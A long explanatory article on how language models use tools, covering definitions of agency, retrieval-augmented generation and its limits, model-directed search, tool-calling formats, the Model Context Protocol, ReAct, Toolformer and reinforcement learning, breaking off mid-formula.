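# Tool use and agency in language models

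## How a language model is connected to other programs

A language model is a neural network that generates text. It cannot open a file, look up a price or send a message by itself, but since 2023 the companies that sell language models have offered developers standard ways to connect them to programs that can. Engineers call this tool use and often call the resulting system an agent. The word "agent" has an older meaning in philosophy, and whether these systems fit it is disputed.

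Suppose a shop manager types the same request into four systems: "What is 18.5% of last month's sales?" The shop took $248,600 last month, so the correct answer is $45,991. All four systems use the same language model and differ only in the software around it.

1. The first system has no other programs. The request goes into the model and an answer comes out. The shop's accounts were not in the text that the developers used for training, so the answer is either an admission that the figure is missing or an invented number.
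2. The second system fetches the sales report before the model runs. Ordinary software searches the shop's files and pastes the report in front of the request, so that the model generates its answer with $248,600 in its input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search happens because a developer arranged it in advance, whatever the model generates.
3. The third system has the report in its input too, along with a description of a calculator program that the developer has supplied. The model generates a short piece of text that names the calculator and gives it 0.185 × 248,600 to work out. The surrounding software runs the calculator, adds 45,991 to the model's input and runs the model again, which now generates the answer.
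4. The fourth system has a program that executes Python code. The model generates a few lines of Python that open the sales file, add up last month's rows and multiply the total by 0.185. The surrounding software executes those lines and returns what they print. Nobody had written that script before the request came in.

This raises the questions of whether any of these systems is an agent and whether it matters if a developer wrote the program beforehand or the model wrote it on the spot. The answers depend partly on the definition of "agent" and partly on how the systems work.

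### What the model computes

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the network as layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Text enters as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. At the far end the network yields, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next given all the tokens so far:

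P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1})

For instance, "be" might get the highest probability after "To be or not to". To produce longer text, software picks a probable token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again on the result. Without a calculator, the model generates "$45,991" in the same way, a few characters at a time.

Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text and code, often trillions of words, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the errors. Millière and Buckner call the result a capable but hardly useful completion engine, because it continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. A second stage, posttraining, adjusts the weights further using examples of requests with good responses and human rankings of the model's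 own responses. Developers can also train a model on examples of tool use. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so they don't take in new information such as last month's sales.

A language model works only from its weights and its context. The context is the model's input text, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents that the software has added, descriptions of the available programs, and whatever the model has generated so far. It has a maximum length, and OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, warns that tool descriptions count against it. The model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so in OpenAI's basic procedure the developer's software sends it the tool descriptions, the original request, the model's call to a calculator, and the calculator's result together.

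The fact that a language model outputs text describes its interface, not the processing that produces the text, so it cannot settle by itself whether the model reasons or pursues anything. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing more than predict tokens. This inference leaves out posttraining and treats the training objective as a complete description of what the network does.

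### What the runtime does

To use another program, a language model generates a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the model's context. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. Engineers call the software that runs the operation a runtime, harness or scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness constructs the model's input, processes its output, calls external programs, tracks the state of the task and repeats the cycle until the task is complete.

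The runtime may be a few dozen lines of code on the developer's own machine, or the model's provider may run it. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and the developer's application typically receives a finished answer along with a record of what ran. The model still only requests the operation and the runtime carries it out, although from outside the model appears to have searched the web itself.

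Every effect on the world passes through the runtime, so the developer can choose how much to settle in code. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a refund tool. If the program already has the number of the order the customer is looking at, code should supply it, not the model. The tool can then take no arguments, and the model's output determines only whether a refund request goes out. When the developer defines a tool, the model's context contains the tool's description and results but never its inner workings, so the model could not distinguish a faulty calculator from a working one until a strange number appeared.

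### What counts as a tool

Researchers have applied the word "tool" to search engines, calculators, single functions in a programming language and even other language models. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) surveys these uses and proposes a definition to cover them. It defines a tool as "a function interface to a computer program that runs externally to the [language model]", where the model generates the function calls and their inputs. The requirement that a tool be external comes from a definition of tool use in animals, in which the tool is an object in the animal's surroundings. The external program can work in any way internally, so a tool may be a calculator that follows written rules or another neural network that translates text.

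Under a strict reading of the definition, the program that fetches the sales report in the second of the shop's four systems is not a tool, because the runtime starts the search and the model generates no call. The same program would become a tool if the model's output could trigger it. Wang and colleagues are less strict and write that retrieval-augmented systems can be seen as using a retriever tool. The strict reading seems better where agency is at issue, because it distinguishes searches started by the model from those started by the runtime.

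In the fourth system, the model calls the Python interpreter, a developer-supplied tool that executes Python code. The throwaway script the model writes is a program, but it is only the input to that tool. The script would itself become a tool if the runtime stored it under a name and let later calls refer to it.

Wang and colleagues sort tools by what they do. Perception tools collect information from the environment, action tools change it, and computation tools only compute a result. A calculator is purely a computation tool. The interpreter can serve all three purposes, depending on the code it receives. The shop's script reads a file and multiplies, and one more line could write the result into the accounts.

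They also distinguish tools that extend a model from tools that merely make a task easier for it. Access to the sales report is an extension, because the model couldn't produce the figure through skill at generating text alone. The calculator is a weaker case, because a current model would very probably get 18.5% of $248,600 right unaided. Wang and colleagues described arithmetic as a known difficulty for language models in 2024, but models have improved a great deal since then. Millière and Buckner report that the best of them solve advanced competition problems in mathematics while still failing on variants of simple trick questions. The calculator adds a procedure that gives the right product every time, provided that the model has passed it the right numbers. For summarising or translating a text, a tool may add nothing, because the obvious tool would be another neural network with no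 great advantage over the first.

### Two uses of the word "agent"

Computer scientists were already uneasy about the word "agent" in the 1990s. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) quotes a 1994 text in which Michael Wooldridge repeats a colleague's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for the field. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had collected 211 definitions of the word from people on Twitter.

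Most engineering definitions of an agent are based on what determines which step a program runs next. Hugging Face, a company that distributes models and software for using them, takes this idea furthest. Its *What are agents?* defines agents as "programs where LLM outputs control the workflow" (LLM stands for large language model) and treats agency as a matter of degree. At the bottom of its scale, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. This level includes the model answering alone and the system that always fetches the report first. The calculator system ranks higher because the model's output selects a function and its inputs. The top level includes systems in which the model acts by writing code and can define its own tools. Anyone who accepts this scale can answer both questions about the shop, but only because the definition settles them.

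Other engineers require more than a single tool call before they call a system an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the term only for systems in which the model directs its own process and its use of tools, and calls a system a workflow if code written in advance fixes the path. Willison says that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The goal implies a stopping condition, and it may come from a user or from another model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also defines an agent by the loop. If the shop's runtime allowed one calculator call and then stopped, the system would have some agency on Hugging Face's scale but arguably would not be an agent under the loop definitions. Van Duijn and colleagues go further and require an agent to use feedback from the world to adapt how it selects actions. OpenAI's definition, in press material that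 Willison quotes, is much vaguer. It covers any system that can work independently on a user's behalf and doesn't mention tools or loops.

These definitions differ, but they mostly concern the model and its runtime together. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) explicitly treats the whole implementation as the thing whose behaviour needs explaining. "The model is an agent" and "the system containing the model is an agent" are therefore separate claims, although people often conflate them.

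An older definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, covers anything that one can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. Wang and colleagues infer that a model with only computation tools arguably falls outside this definition. The calculator would then not help qualify the shop system as an agent, even though the model's output controls when the calculator runs. Their reading is also generous, because they accept either perception or action, while Russell and Norvig join the two with "and".

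The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* distinguishes a broad sense of the word, in which anything that affects other things is an agent, from the narrower sense that most of the debate concerns. In the narrower sense, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which typically means acting for a reason. On the classic view, a reason combines a goal with some idea of how to reach it. The shop manager who picks up a calculator wants the figure and believes that the calculator will give it, and on the standard theory this want and this belief cause her to pick it up. Whether the calculator system is an agent in this sense depends on whether anything in it plays those two parts. Some philosophers find the standard theory too demanding and allow more basic kinds of agency in creatures without beliefs or desires. Others, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, propose conditions that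 a trained model might conceivably meet, such as sensitivity to how far an output helps to bring about a later result.

According to *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025), critics of the engineering usage of "agent" argue that these systems have no goal-directedness independent of their prompts. The paper also raises the possibility that the word is a metaphor convenient for interface design and marketing. Willison accepts the word for tools in a loop but agrees with the critics about goals. He writes that humans form their own goals and intentions, while AI agents do not.

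The two uses require different evidence. A programmer can read the runtime's code to find out whether a model's output controls a program's flow, but not whether the model has a goal or whether the user's request is the only goal in the system. The uses also differ on whether it matters who wrote the program. Hugging Face puts writing one's own tools at the top of its scale, whereas the standard philosophical conception has no condition about who made the means an agent uses.

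## How retrieval-augmented generation works

In the second of the shop's four systems, ordinary software found the sales report and pasted it into the model's input. A developer can name the right file in code if the shop has only a handful, but with thousands of files, the software has to find the few passages relevant to a question. Most RAG systems do this partly with additional neural networks that turn text into lists of numbers.

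A typical system works in eight steps. Four are explicit, meaning that they follow procedures written in code: splitting the documents, indexing them, finding the nearest vectors and inserting text into the context. The other four are learned, meaning that they depend on weights fitted to data: encoding the passages, encoding the question, re-ranking the results and generating the answer.

### Preparing the documents

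The first three steps happen before anyone asks a question. A program splits the documents into passages, usually by a simple rule. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that named the technique, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut every Wikipedia article into 100-word pieces, which gave 21 million passages. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) split an archive of 46,709 government records into 117,786 passages. Their program cuts only at the ends of sentences and packs as many sentences as will fit into 500 characters. Neither rule accounts for meaning, so a cut can separate a date from the event it belongs to.

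An encoder then turns each passage into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers also called an embedding. The encoder that Lewis and colleagues used produces 768 numbers per passage, and the largest in research use produce about 4,096. Training adjusts the encoder so that a passage's vector lies close to the vectors of questions that the passage answers, without anyone choosing what each number represents.

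In the third step, a program stores the vectors in an index, a data structure that lets the system search without comparing each question with every passage. Fast indexes are often approximate and occasionally miss a close vector. Many systems, including Chen and colleagues', keep a second index of plain words. BM25, an explicit formula from the 1990s, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

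### From a question to an answer

When a question arrives, a learned encoder turns it into a vector of the same length as the passage vectors. An explicit program then computes the inner product of the question's vector and a passage's vector by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. The passages with the highest totals are selected.

The passage encoder compresses each passage before anyone asks the question, so it may lose details. A re-ranker makes up for some of this. It is a learned component that takes the question and one passage as a single input and scores the passage's relevance. Running it on millions of passages would take far too long, so systems apply it only to the short list from the first search. In Chen and colleagues' system, an explicit rule merges the vector search and word search results by each passage's position in the two lists. The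 re-ranker then sorts the merged list, the runtime pastes the best 15 passages into the context, and the language model generates the answer.

A retrieval-augmented model can answer from information stored in its weights as well as from the retrieved passages, because the passages are only additional tokens in its context. Lewis and colleagues looked at questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer. On one standard set, their system still answered 11.8% of these correctly, whereas a program that could only copy text from the passages would have scored zero.

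### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues described the whole process as one probability calculation. Write x for the question, y for an answer and z for a passage. Then

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

where the sum runs over the k passages that the search returned. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage, and the second is the probability that the language model generates the answer when that passage is in its context. The weight comes from the vectors:

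p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z) · q(x))

Here d(z) is the passage's vector, q(x) is the question's vector and the dot stands for the inner product. The symbol ∝ means that the system divides each exponential by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the shop manager asks "What were last month's sales?" and each vector has only two numbers. The question's vector is (2, 1). The last two columns concern the correct answer, $248,600. All the figures are invented.

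| Passage | d(z) | Score | exp(score) | p(z\|x) | p(y\|x, z) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: last month's sales report | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.90 | 0.599 |
| B: the previous month's report | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| C: the staff rota | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.613, so the system gives the correct answer a probability of about 61%.

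Now suppose that the question encoder had produced (1, 2) instead, with the same language model and documents. The scores become 1, 2 and −1.5, passage B gets 72% of the weight, and the probability of the correct answer drops to 0.27. If the language model gives the previous month's figure a probability of 0.90 when it has passage B, then that wrong figure has an overall probability of at least 0.64.

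The formula also explains how Lewis and colleagues could train the retriever without telling it which passages were right. They adjusted the weights to raise p(y|x) for known pairs of questions and answers. Because p(z|x) is a factor in that number, the adjustment also moved the question's vector towards passages that made the right answer likely. They left the passage encoder alone, since changing it would have meant encoding the collection again at intervals. (The retriever did not start from nothing: it had earlier training on questions with known answer passages.)

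In a second version of the method, the system computes the sum separately for each token, so different parts of an answer can draw on different passages. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) contrasts this with the first version, which sums the probability of a whole response over single documents. When Lewis and colleagues used the second version to generate a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, the passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had most of the weight as the model began that title. After the title's first token, the weights evened out, and the language model could complete the title without any passage. The passage seems to have influenced which book came up, while the model's parameters supplied the rest of the title.

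Systems like that of Chen and colleagues no longer compute this sum. They put all the chosen passages into one context, so the retriever's scores determine only which passages are included. How much each passage affects the output then depends on the language model's internal processing, and a table like the one above can't show it.

### Limits of search by vectors

Vector search can only return a set of passages if some question vector scores all of them above everything else in the collection. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that short vectors cannot achieve this for every set. Take n passages, of which a question should return k, and let all vectors have length 1 and contain d numbers. Require a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score of a wanted passage and the highest score of an unwanted one. If every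 possible set of k passages is to be retrievable, then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. The proof is a packing argument. Two different sets need question vectors at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many vectors at that distance. For a million passages and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 numbers per vector when each question has 2 relevant passages, 425 when it has 100, and 3,296 when it has 1,000.

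Weller and colleagues then built a seemingly trivial test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct descriptions. Leading encoders struggled to find even 20% of the correct descriptions when they could return 100 per question. BM25 came close to a perfect score because the word in the question also appears in the description. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms in a small version with 46 descriptions, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below that of most of the encoders.

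The proof does not explain these failures, however. Weller and colleagues found that vectors of 12 numbers are enough for the small version if a program that has the right answers sets the numbers directly, yet encoders with far longer vectors failed on it. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that a length on the order of k · log n is enough for nearly the largest gap that any length would allow, where n is the number of passages in the collection and k is the number that a question should return. The required length therefore grows very slowly with n and much faster with k. The bound hardly matters for the shop, where one or two passages normally answer a question.

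The question encoder seems to be the weak point. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the passage vectors of 20 test collections fixed and used an optimiser to search for the best vector for each question. These vectors retrieved over 95% of the right passages on nearly all the collections, while learned question encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. Extra training on questions from the same collection barely improved retrieval for new questions. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the documents that answer them, the larger encoder found 98% of the right passages for its training questions and 25% for new questions.

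The optimiser was given the right passages, so its result proves only that good question vectors exist. An encoder has to produce those vectors from the question alone, which may be hard in principle. Wikum and colleagues built an artificial task in which a small network could encode every question perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to do better than chance. It is unknown whether real questions resemble this task.

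Language models do much better when they can read the documents directly. Weller and colleagues put all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions from the small version into the context of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it answered every question correctly. The best encoder found under 60% of the right descriptions when it could return two per question. No context can hold millions of passages, so search remains necessary, but this result gives developers a reason to involve the language model in the search.

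### Fixed and model-directed retrieval

In a fixed pipeline, the runtime searches once for every question and then runs the language model. In a model-directed system, called agentic RAG, search is a tool the model can call, so the runtime searches only when the model generates a query.

| Decision | Fixed pipeline | Model-directed system |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to search at all | Runtime | Model |
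| What the query should be | Runtime: the user's words, or a rewriting step that always runs | Model |
| Whether to search again | Runtime | Model, up to a limit in the runtime |
| Which passages match the query | Retriever | Retriever |
| How many results to return | Runtime | Runtime, in most systems |

When the model controls retrieval, it decides at each turn whether to search or answer, and it writes each query. A fixed pipeline may also use a language model to rewrite the question, but its code determines in advance that the rewriting happens and that search results cannot lead to another search. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these systems, accordingly counts a system as one-shot if no later search depends on earlier results, even if the system has a planning component. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model as controlling when, what and how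 to retrieve. The "how" is only partly right, because the encoders, the index and the re-ranker do the same work in both designs.

The runtime also has final control over when the loop stops. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system whose loop ends when the model generates an answer or after 15 rounds, when the runtime makes the model answer from whatever is in the context. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to make these choices well. Whether making them is a sign of agency depends on how agency is defined.

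Suresh and colleagues report the largest gains. On BRIGHT, a single search ranked a correct document first for 8.4% of questions, and the model-directed loop did so for 49.6%. This comparison overstates the loop's advantage because Microsoft built the underlying search engine for speed and scale. The best stand-alone encoder the researchers tested, a fairer baseline, reached 27.8%. Better searching also doesn't account for all of the loop's score, because the model had opened documents and scored its own citations before the researchers measured the ranking. The loop used an average of 52,300 tokens per question, compared with 20,400 for the single search.

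Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, tested the decisions one at a time against a fixed pipeline with its own remedy for each:

- For whether to search, they mixed questions that needed the document collection with questions that didn't. The model did slightly better than a fixed routing program on finance and English grammar, with F1 scores (which combine missed and needless searches) of 98.8 against 95.7 and 99.8 against 96.6. On factual claims to check against Wikipedia it did much worse, at 64.6 against 87.9.
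- For the wording of queries, the model scored 55.6 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, averaged over four datasets, and a rewriting step that always ran scored 52.8.
- For repeated searching, the fixed pipeline won. Its re-ranker, combined with rewriting, brought the ranking score to 49.5, while the model-directed system got 43.9, slightly below a plain single search. The model searched again in only 10% of cases, and on average 53% of the documents it got back were the same as before.

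The model-directed system also took 3.3 times as many input tokens and 1.5 times as long.

Ferrazzi and colleagues' results suggest that the model did poorly on factual claims because it searched too little, although they attribute the poor result to needless searches. The system that always searched has a recall of 100, so recall must measure how often a system searched when it should have. The model's recall was 49.3, which means it skipped about half of the searches it needed. A plausible reason is that a claim about a well-known fact looks like something the model can judge from its weights alone.

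Chen and colleagues made the best-controlled comparison. Both of their systems used the same search program and the same language model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 120 questions about the Taiwanese archive. The fixed pipeline turned each question into several queries, searched once and passed 15 passages to the model. The model-directed system got five passages per search, and the model's output determined how many searches it ran. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers that a third model had generated from the correct document. The averages were 4.12 for the fixed pipeline and 4.21 for the model-directed system, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.65). The model-directed system did better on 41 questions, the fixed pipeline did better on 44, and they tied on 35.

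Although the two systems nearly tied overall, the model-directed system led by 0.54 points on average on the 18 questions where the correct document turned up only in a later search. This may explain why Suresh and colleagues found a much larger effect, since BRIGHT consists of questions on which a first search tends to fail. Further searching has less to fix when the fixed pipeline already includes several queries and a good re-ranker, and one document holds the answer. Chen and colleagues also had a language model choose between the two finished answers to each question. This raised the average to 4.36, where a perfect chooser would have reached 4.45, but it required running both systems.

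A model that writes its own search queries may not need vector search. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes tests in which grep, a program that finds exact strings of text, outperformed vector search on questions about past conversations, with every combination of model and runtime. The model can try one synonym after another, which BM25 alone cannot do. The advantage doesn't seem to be general. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about long company filings, Suresh and colleagues report that their system answered 92% of questions correctly, compared with 33% for another group's system that relied on keyword search. Other differences between the two systems could account for part of the gap.

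According to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the cost of ordinary retrieval depends mainly on the size of the index, and the cost of model-directed retrieval on how many steps and tokens the model uses. A shop owner can therefore estimate the first cost in advance, but the second varies with each question.

### Right passage, wrong answer

Better searching cannot remove every error. Suresh and colleagues also ran FinanceBench without search, giving the language model the full page that contained the evidence for each question. It answered 94% of the 150 questions correctly and got the other nine wrong.

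Errors can also arise between the search and the context. Chen and colleagues used a question about an edict that an official relayed on the ninth day of the fifth month. The splitting program had cut the relevant document into two parts, one with the date and the edict and the other with only a later date, the twelfth. The fixed pipeline's code keeps one passage per document to avoid duplicates, and it kept the wrong part. The pipeline's answer, that no such record existed, received the lowest possible grade, although the search had found the right document. The model-directed system retrieved the same useless passage on its third search, then put the date back into its query and found the other part on its fourth.

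The result was the opposite for another question, which asks how much customs revenue officials actually transferred to Fujian. The correct answer is 340,000 taels of silver, after two deductions. In its second query, the model replaced "final actual total" with the broader "total amount allocated", and the search returned a separate, later transfer. The model then stopped searching and added three transfers to get 1,100,000 taels. Every figure in the sum came from a retrieved passage, so a reader who checked the citations would have found support for each one.

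## How tool calling works

In model-directed retrieval, a search begins when the model generates a call. Calls to a calculator, a refund program or a database work the same way.

### One call from start to finish

The third of the shop's four systems had a calculator. Before anyone uses it, the developer writes a definition of the tool, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data:

```json
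{"name": "calculator",
 "description": "Works out an arithmetic expression.",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
                "properties": {"expression": {"type": "string"}},
                "required": ["expression"]}}
```

The description is ordinary prose about what the tool does. The schema, under "parameters", lists the arguments the tool accepts, their types, and which ones are required. The runtime places the definition in the context along with the manager's request. The model processes the definition like any other input text, so a vague description can lead to missed or needless calls.

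If developers have trained the model on tool use, a request that fits a listed tool makes a call a likely continuation:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "calculator",
 "arguments": {"expression": "0.185 * 248600"}}
```

When the call is complete, generation stops and the runtime parses the text. It checks that a tool with this name exists, that the arguments fit the schema and that the user or developer permits the operation. A calculator hardly needs permission, but before a tool deletes customer records, a careful developer makes the runtime ask the user. The runtime then executes the program and adds the output to the context, with an id that ties it to the call:

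```json
{"id": "call_1", "result": "45991"}
```

The model runs again on the longer context and generates either the answer or another call. If the program fails, the runtime usually adds the error message in place of a result, and the model can generate a corrected call. The loop ends when the model generates an answer without a call, or when the runtime reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a loop in 23 lines of pseudocode. If the model's output contains a search query, the runtime runs the search and inserts the results. If it contains an answer, the loop ends. If it contains neither, the runtime appends "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and lets the model continue. A reader of the transcript would think the model wrote that sentence, but the developers did.

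One missing bracket can make a call unreadable. Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding, in which a program works out from the schema which tokens could come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If V is the set of permitted tokens and p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is

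p′(t) = p(t) / Σ_{s∈V} p(s) for t in V, and 0 for every other token.

Suppose the runtime offers two tools, "calculator" and "search", and each name is a single token. The model gives them probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05, and the remaining 0.35 to names that don't exist, such as "calc". Constrained decoding rules out the nonexistent names and rescales the rest, which gives "calculator" 0.92 and "search" 0.08.

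Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of a call. The expression 0.185 * 284600 is valid even if two of its digits are swapped. Constrained decoding can also contribute to an error. If a refund tool requires an order number and the customer hasn't given one, the model should ask for it. But once the model has started the call, constrained decoding permits only tokens that fit an order number, so the model generates one.

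In a typical system, the model's output determines:

- whether to call a tool or answer;
- which of the available tools to call, and with what arguments;
- how to use the result, including whether to call again.

The developer's code, through the runtime, determines:

- which tools are available and how the context describes them;
- whether a piece of output counts as a valid call and whether it may run;
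- which program actually runs under the tool's name;
- how much of the result enters the context;
- when the loop has to stop.

### The Model Context Protocol

In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes how a model with no connections to other systems lists the steps of a task, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email by hand. A company that connects ten applications to ten services could end up writing a hundred separate connections. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to other systems.

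A service that supports the protocol runs a program called a server, which offers tools. The runtime contains a client, which requests the server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. The model generates calls as before, and the client wraps each one in a standard message:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "calculator",
            "arguments": {"expression": "0.185 * 248600"}}}
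```

A real message also includes the protocol version and details of the client. The project that maintains the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

The main change in the current version, dated 28 July 2026, is that the protocol no longer has sessions. Client and server used to open a session by exchanging messages, and later requests belonged to it. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. A tool that has to keep track of something between calls, such as a half-filled order, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session data, because the identifier is in the model's context and the model can pass it from one tool to another. However, the model also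 has to copy the identifier correctly.

The new version also changes how a server gets information from the user in the middle of a call. The server returns a result marked "input_required" with its questions, and the client resends the original call with the answers. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, the database company Supabase gives the example of asking the user to confirm a query that would delete data. The same release starts to phase out "sampling", a feature that lets a server request text from the client's language model, but sampling will work for at least another twelve months.

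Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. In November 2026 the MCP project also published a draft extension for files. The tool's schema marks an argument as a file, and the client fills it in instead of the model. Before the file is sent anywhere, the application gets the user's approval or, if no user is present, follows a policy for the agent. A large file then goes straight to its destination without the model having to process its contents.

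### Learning from examples

The simplest way to get a model to call tools is to put examples in its context. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) did this with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, without changing its weights. It used six worked examples for questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and three for checking factual claims.

Each example consists of thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is generated text, such as a plan for the next search. The runtime doesn't act on it, but it becomes part of the context, so it can influence the next action. An action is a call, in this case to search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page or finish with an answer. An observation is the result of a call, which the runtime adds to the context.

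On factual claims, ReAct was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 58.9% for calls without thoughts and 56.3% for chain of thought, which is reasoning text without calls. On the multi-passage questions, chain of thought did best with 29.4%, followed by ReAct with 27.4% and calls alone with 25.7%. Yao and colleagues examined 200 transcripts from the multi-passage questions by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model kept repeating the same thought and call, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

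Yao and colleagues reported much larger gains on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes their explanation. Based on its tests, the paper attributes the gains to examples that closely resembled the task, rather than to alternating thoughts and actions or to the content of the thoughts. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms could worsen the results. Despite this criticism, van Duijn and colleagues still describe a harness as a loop of reasoning, acting and observing.

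Training works better than putting examples in the prompt, at least for smaller models. Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 transcripts that had led to correct answers. The trained version with 8 billion parameters then did better than the 62-billion-parameter version did with any of the prompting methods.

Such transcripts are expensive if people have to write them. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way for a model to produce its own training examples from ordinary web text:

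1. A prompt with a few examples leads the model to insert possible calls into the text.
2. Software executes these calls.
3. A filter keeps a call only if its result makes the following words easier to predict.
4. The researchers train the model on the text with the remaining calls and their results in place.

The filter relies on a prediction loss, which is low when the model gives the actual next tokens a high probability. For a call at position i in a text x₁, x₂, …, the loss is

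L(z) = −Σ_{j≥i} w_{j−i} · log p(x_j | z, x₁, …, x_{j−1})

where z is extra text in front of the document. The weights w fall from 1/3 for the first token after the call to 1/15 for the fifth, and are zero after that. Schick and colleagues compare two numbers:

- L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result.
- L⁻ is the smaller of two losses: when z is empty, and when z contains the call without its result.

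The filter keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold chosen for each tool.

Suppose the sentence "18.5% of last month's sales of $248,600 is $45,991" has a calculator call just before the last figure. The loss is 3.0 with no call, 2.6 with the call alone, and 0.9 with the call and its result. Then L⁻ is 2.6, the difference is 1.7, and the call passes a threshold of 1.0. The call alone lowers the loss a little because the expression 0.185 × 248,600 suggests that a product will follow. If we compared 0.9 with 3.0 instead, we would count this help as the calculator's.

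In real text, a question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08 when placed before the words "6,853 kilometers". A call that divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02, because the 23 in the text was a percentage. Some useless calls scored well. For a web page that urged readers to catch "this fast train to success", a Wikipedia search returned a passage about a song from 1971, which still reduced the loss by 0.92. The filter measures how predictable the text becomes, which only roughly matches how useful the call is. It is also wasteful, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents.

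The trained model produces an arrow where a result belongs. The runtime then interrupts generation, runs the tool and inserts the result. Without the interruption, the model would presumably generate a plausible result itself, since results followed arrows throughout its training text.

The runtime also affected how often the model called tools. Schick and colleagues let a call begin whenever the marker that starts one was among the ten most likely next tokens. On one test of factual knowledge, this raised the share of questions on which the model called a tool from 40% to 98%. They also allowed only one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly. Toolformer therefore couldn't refine a failed search or pass one tool's result to another, and its training text contained no examples of chained calls.

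### Learning from whole episodes

Toolformer's filter scores a call using the next five tokens, but the value of a search may become clear only several steps later. Reinforcement learning can account for this delay. The model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt, with all its calls and results, is called an episode. A program scores each episode, and training makes the tokens in better episodes more likely and those in worse episodes less likely.

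Jin and colleagues used this method to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to search Wikipedia. An episode earned a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The model received no separate reward for searching, writing good queries or reasoning soundly. Its instructions explained how to write a query and allowed any number of searches, although the runtime imposed a limit.

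An episode contains text that the model didn't generate, and training has to skip it. Leaving out some safeguards that limit the size of each update, training increases

(1/N) Σ_t I(y_t) · A_t · log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

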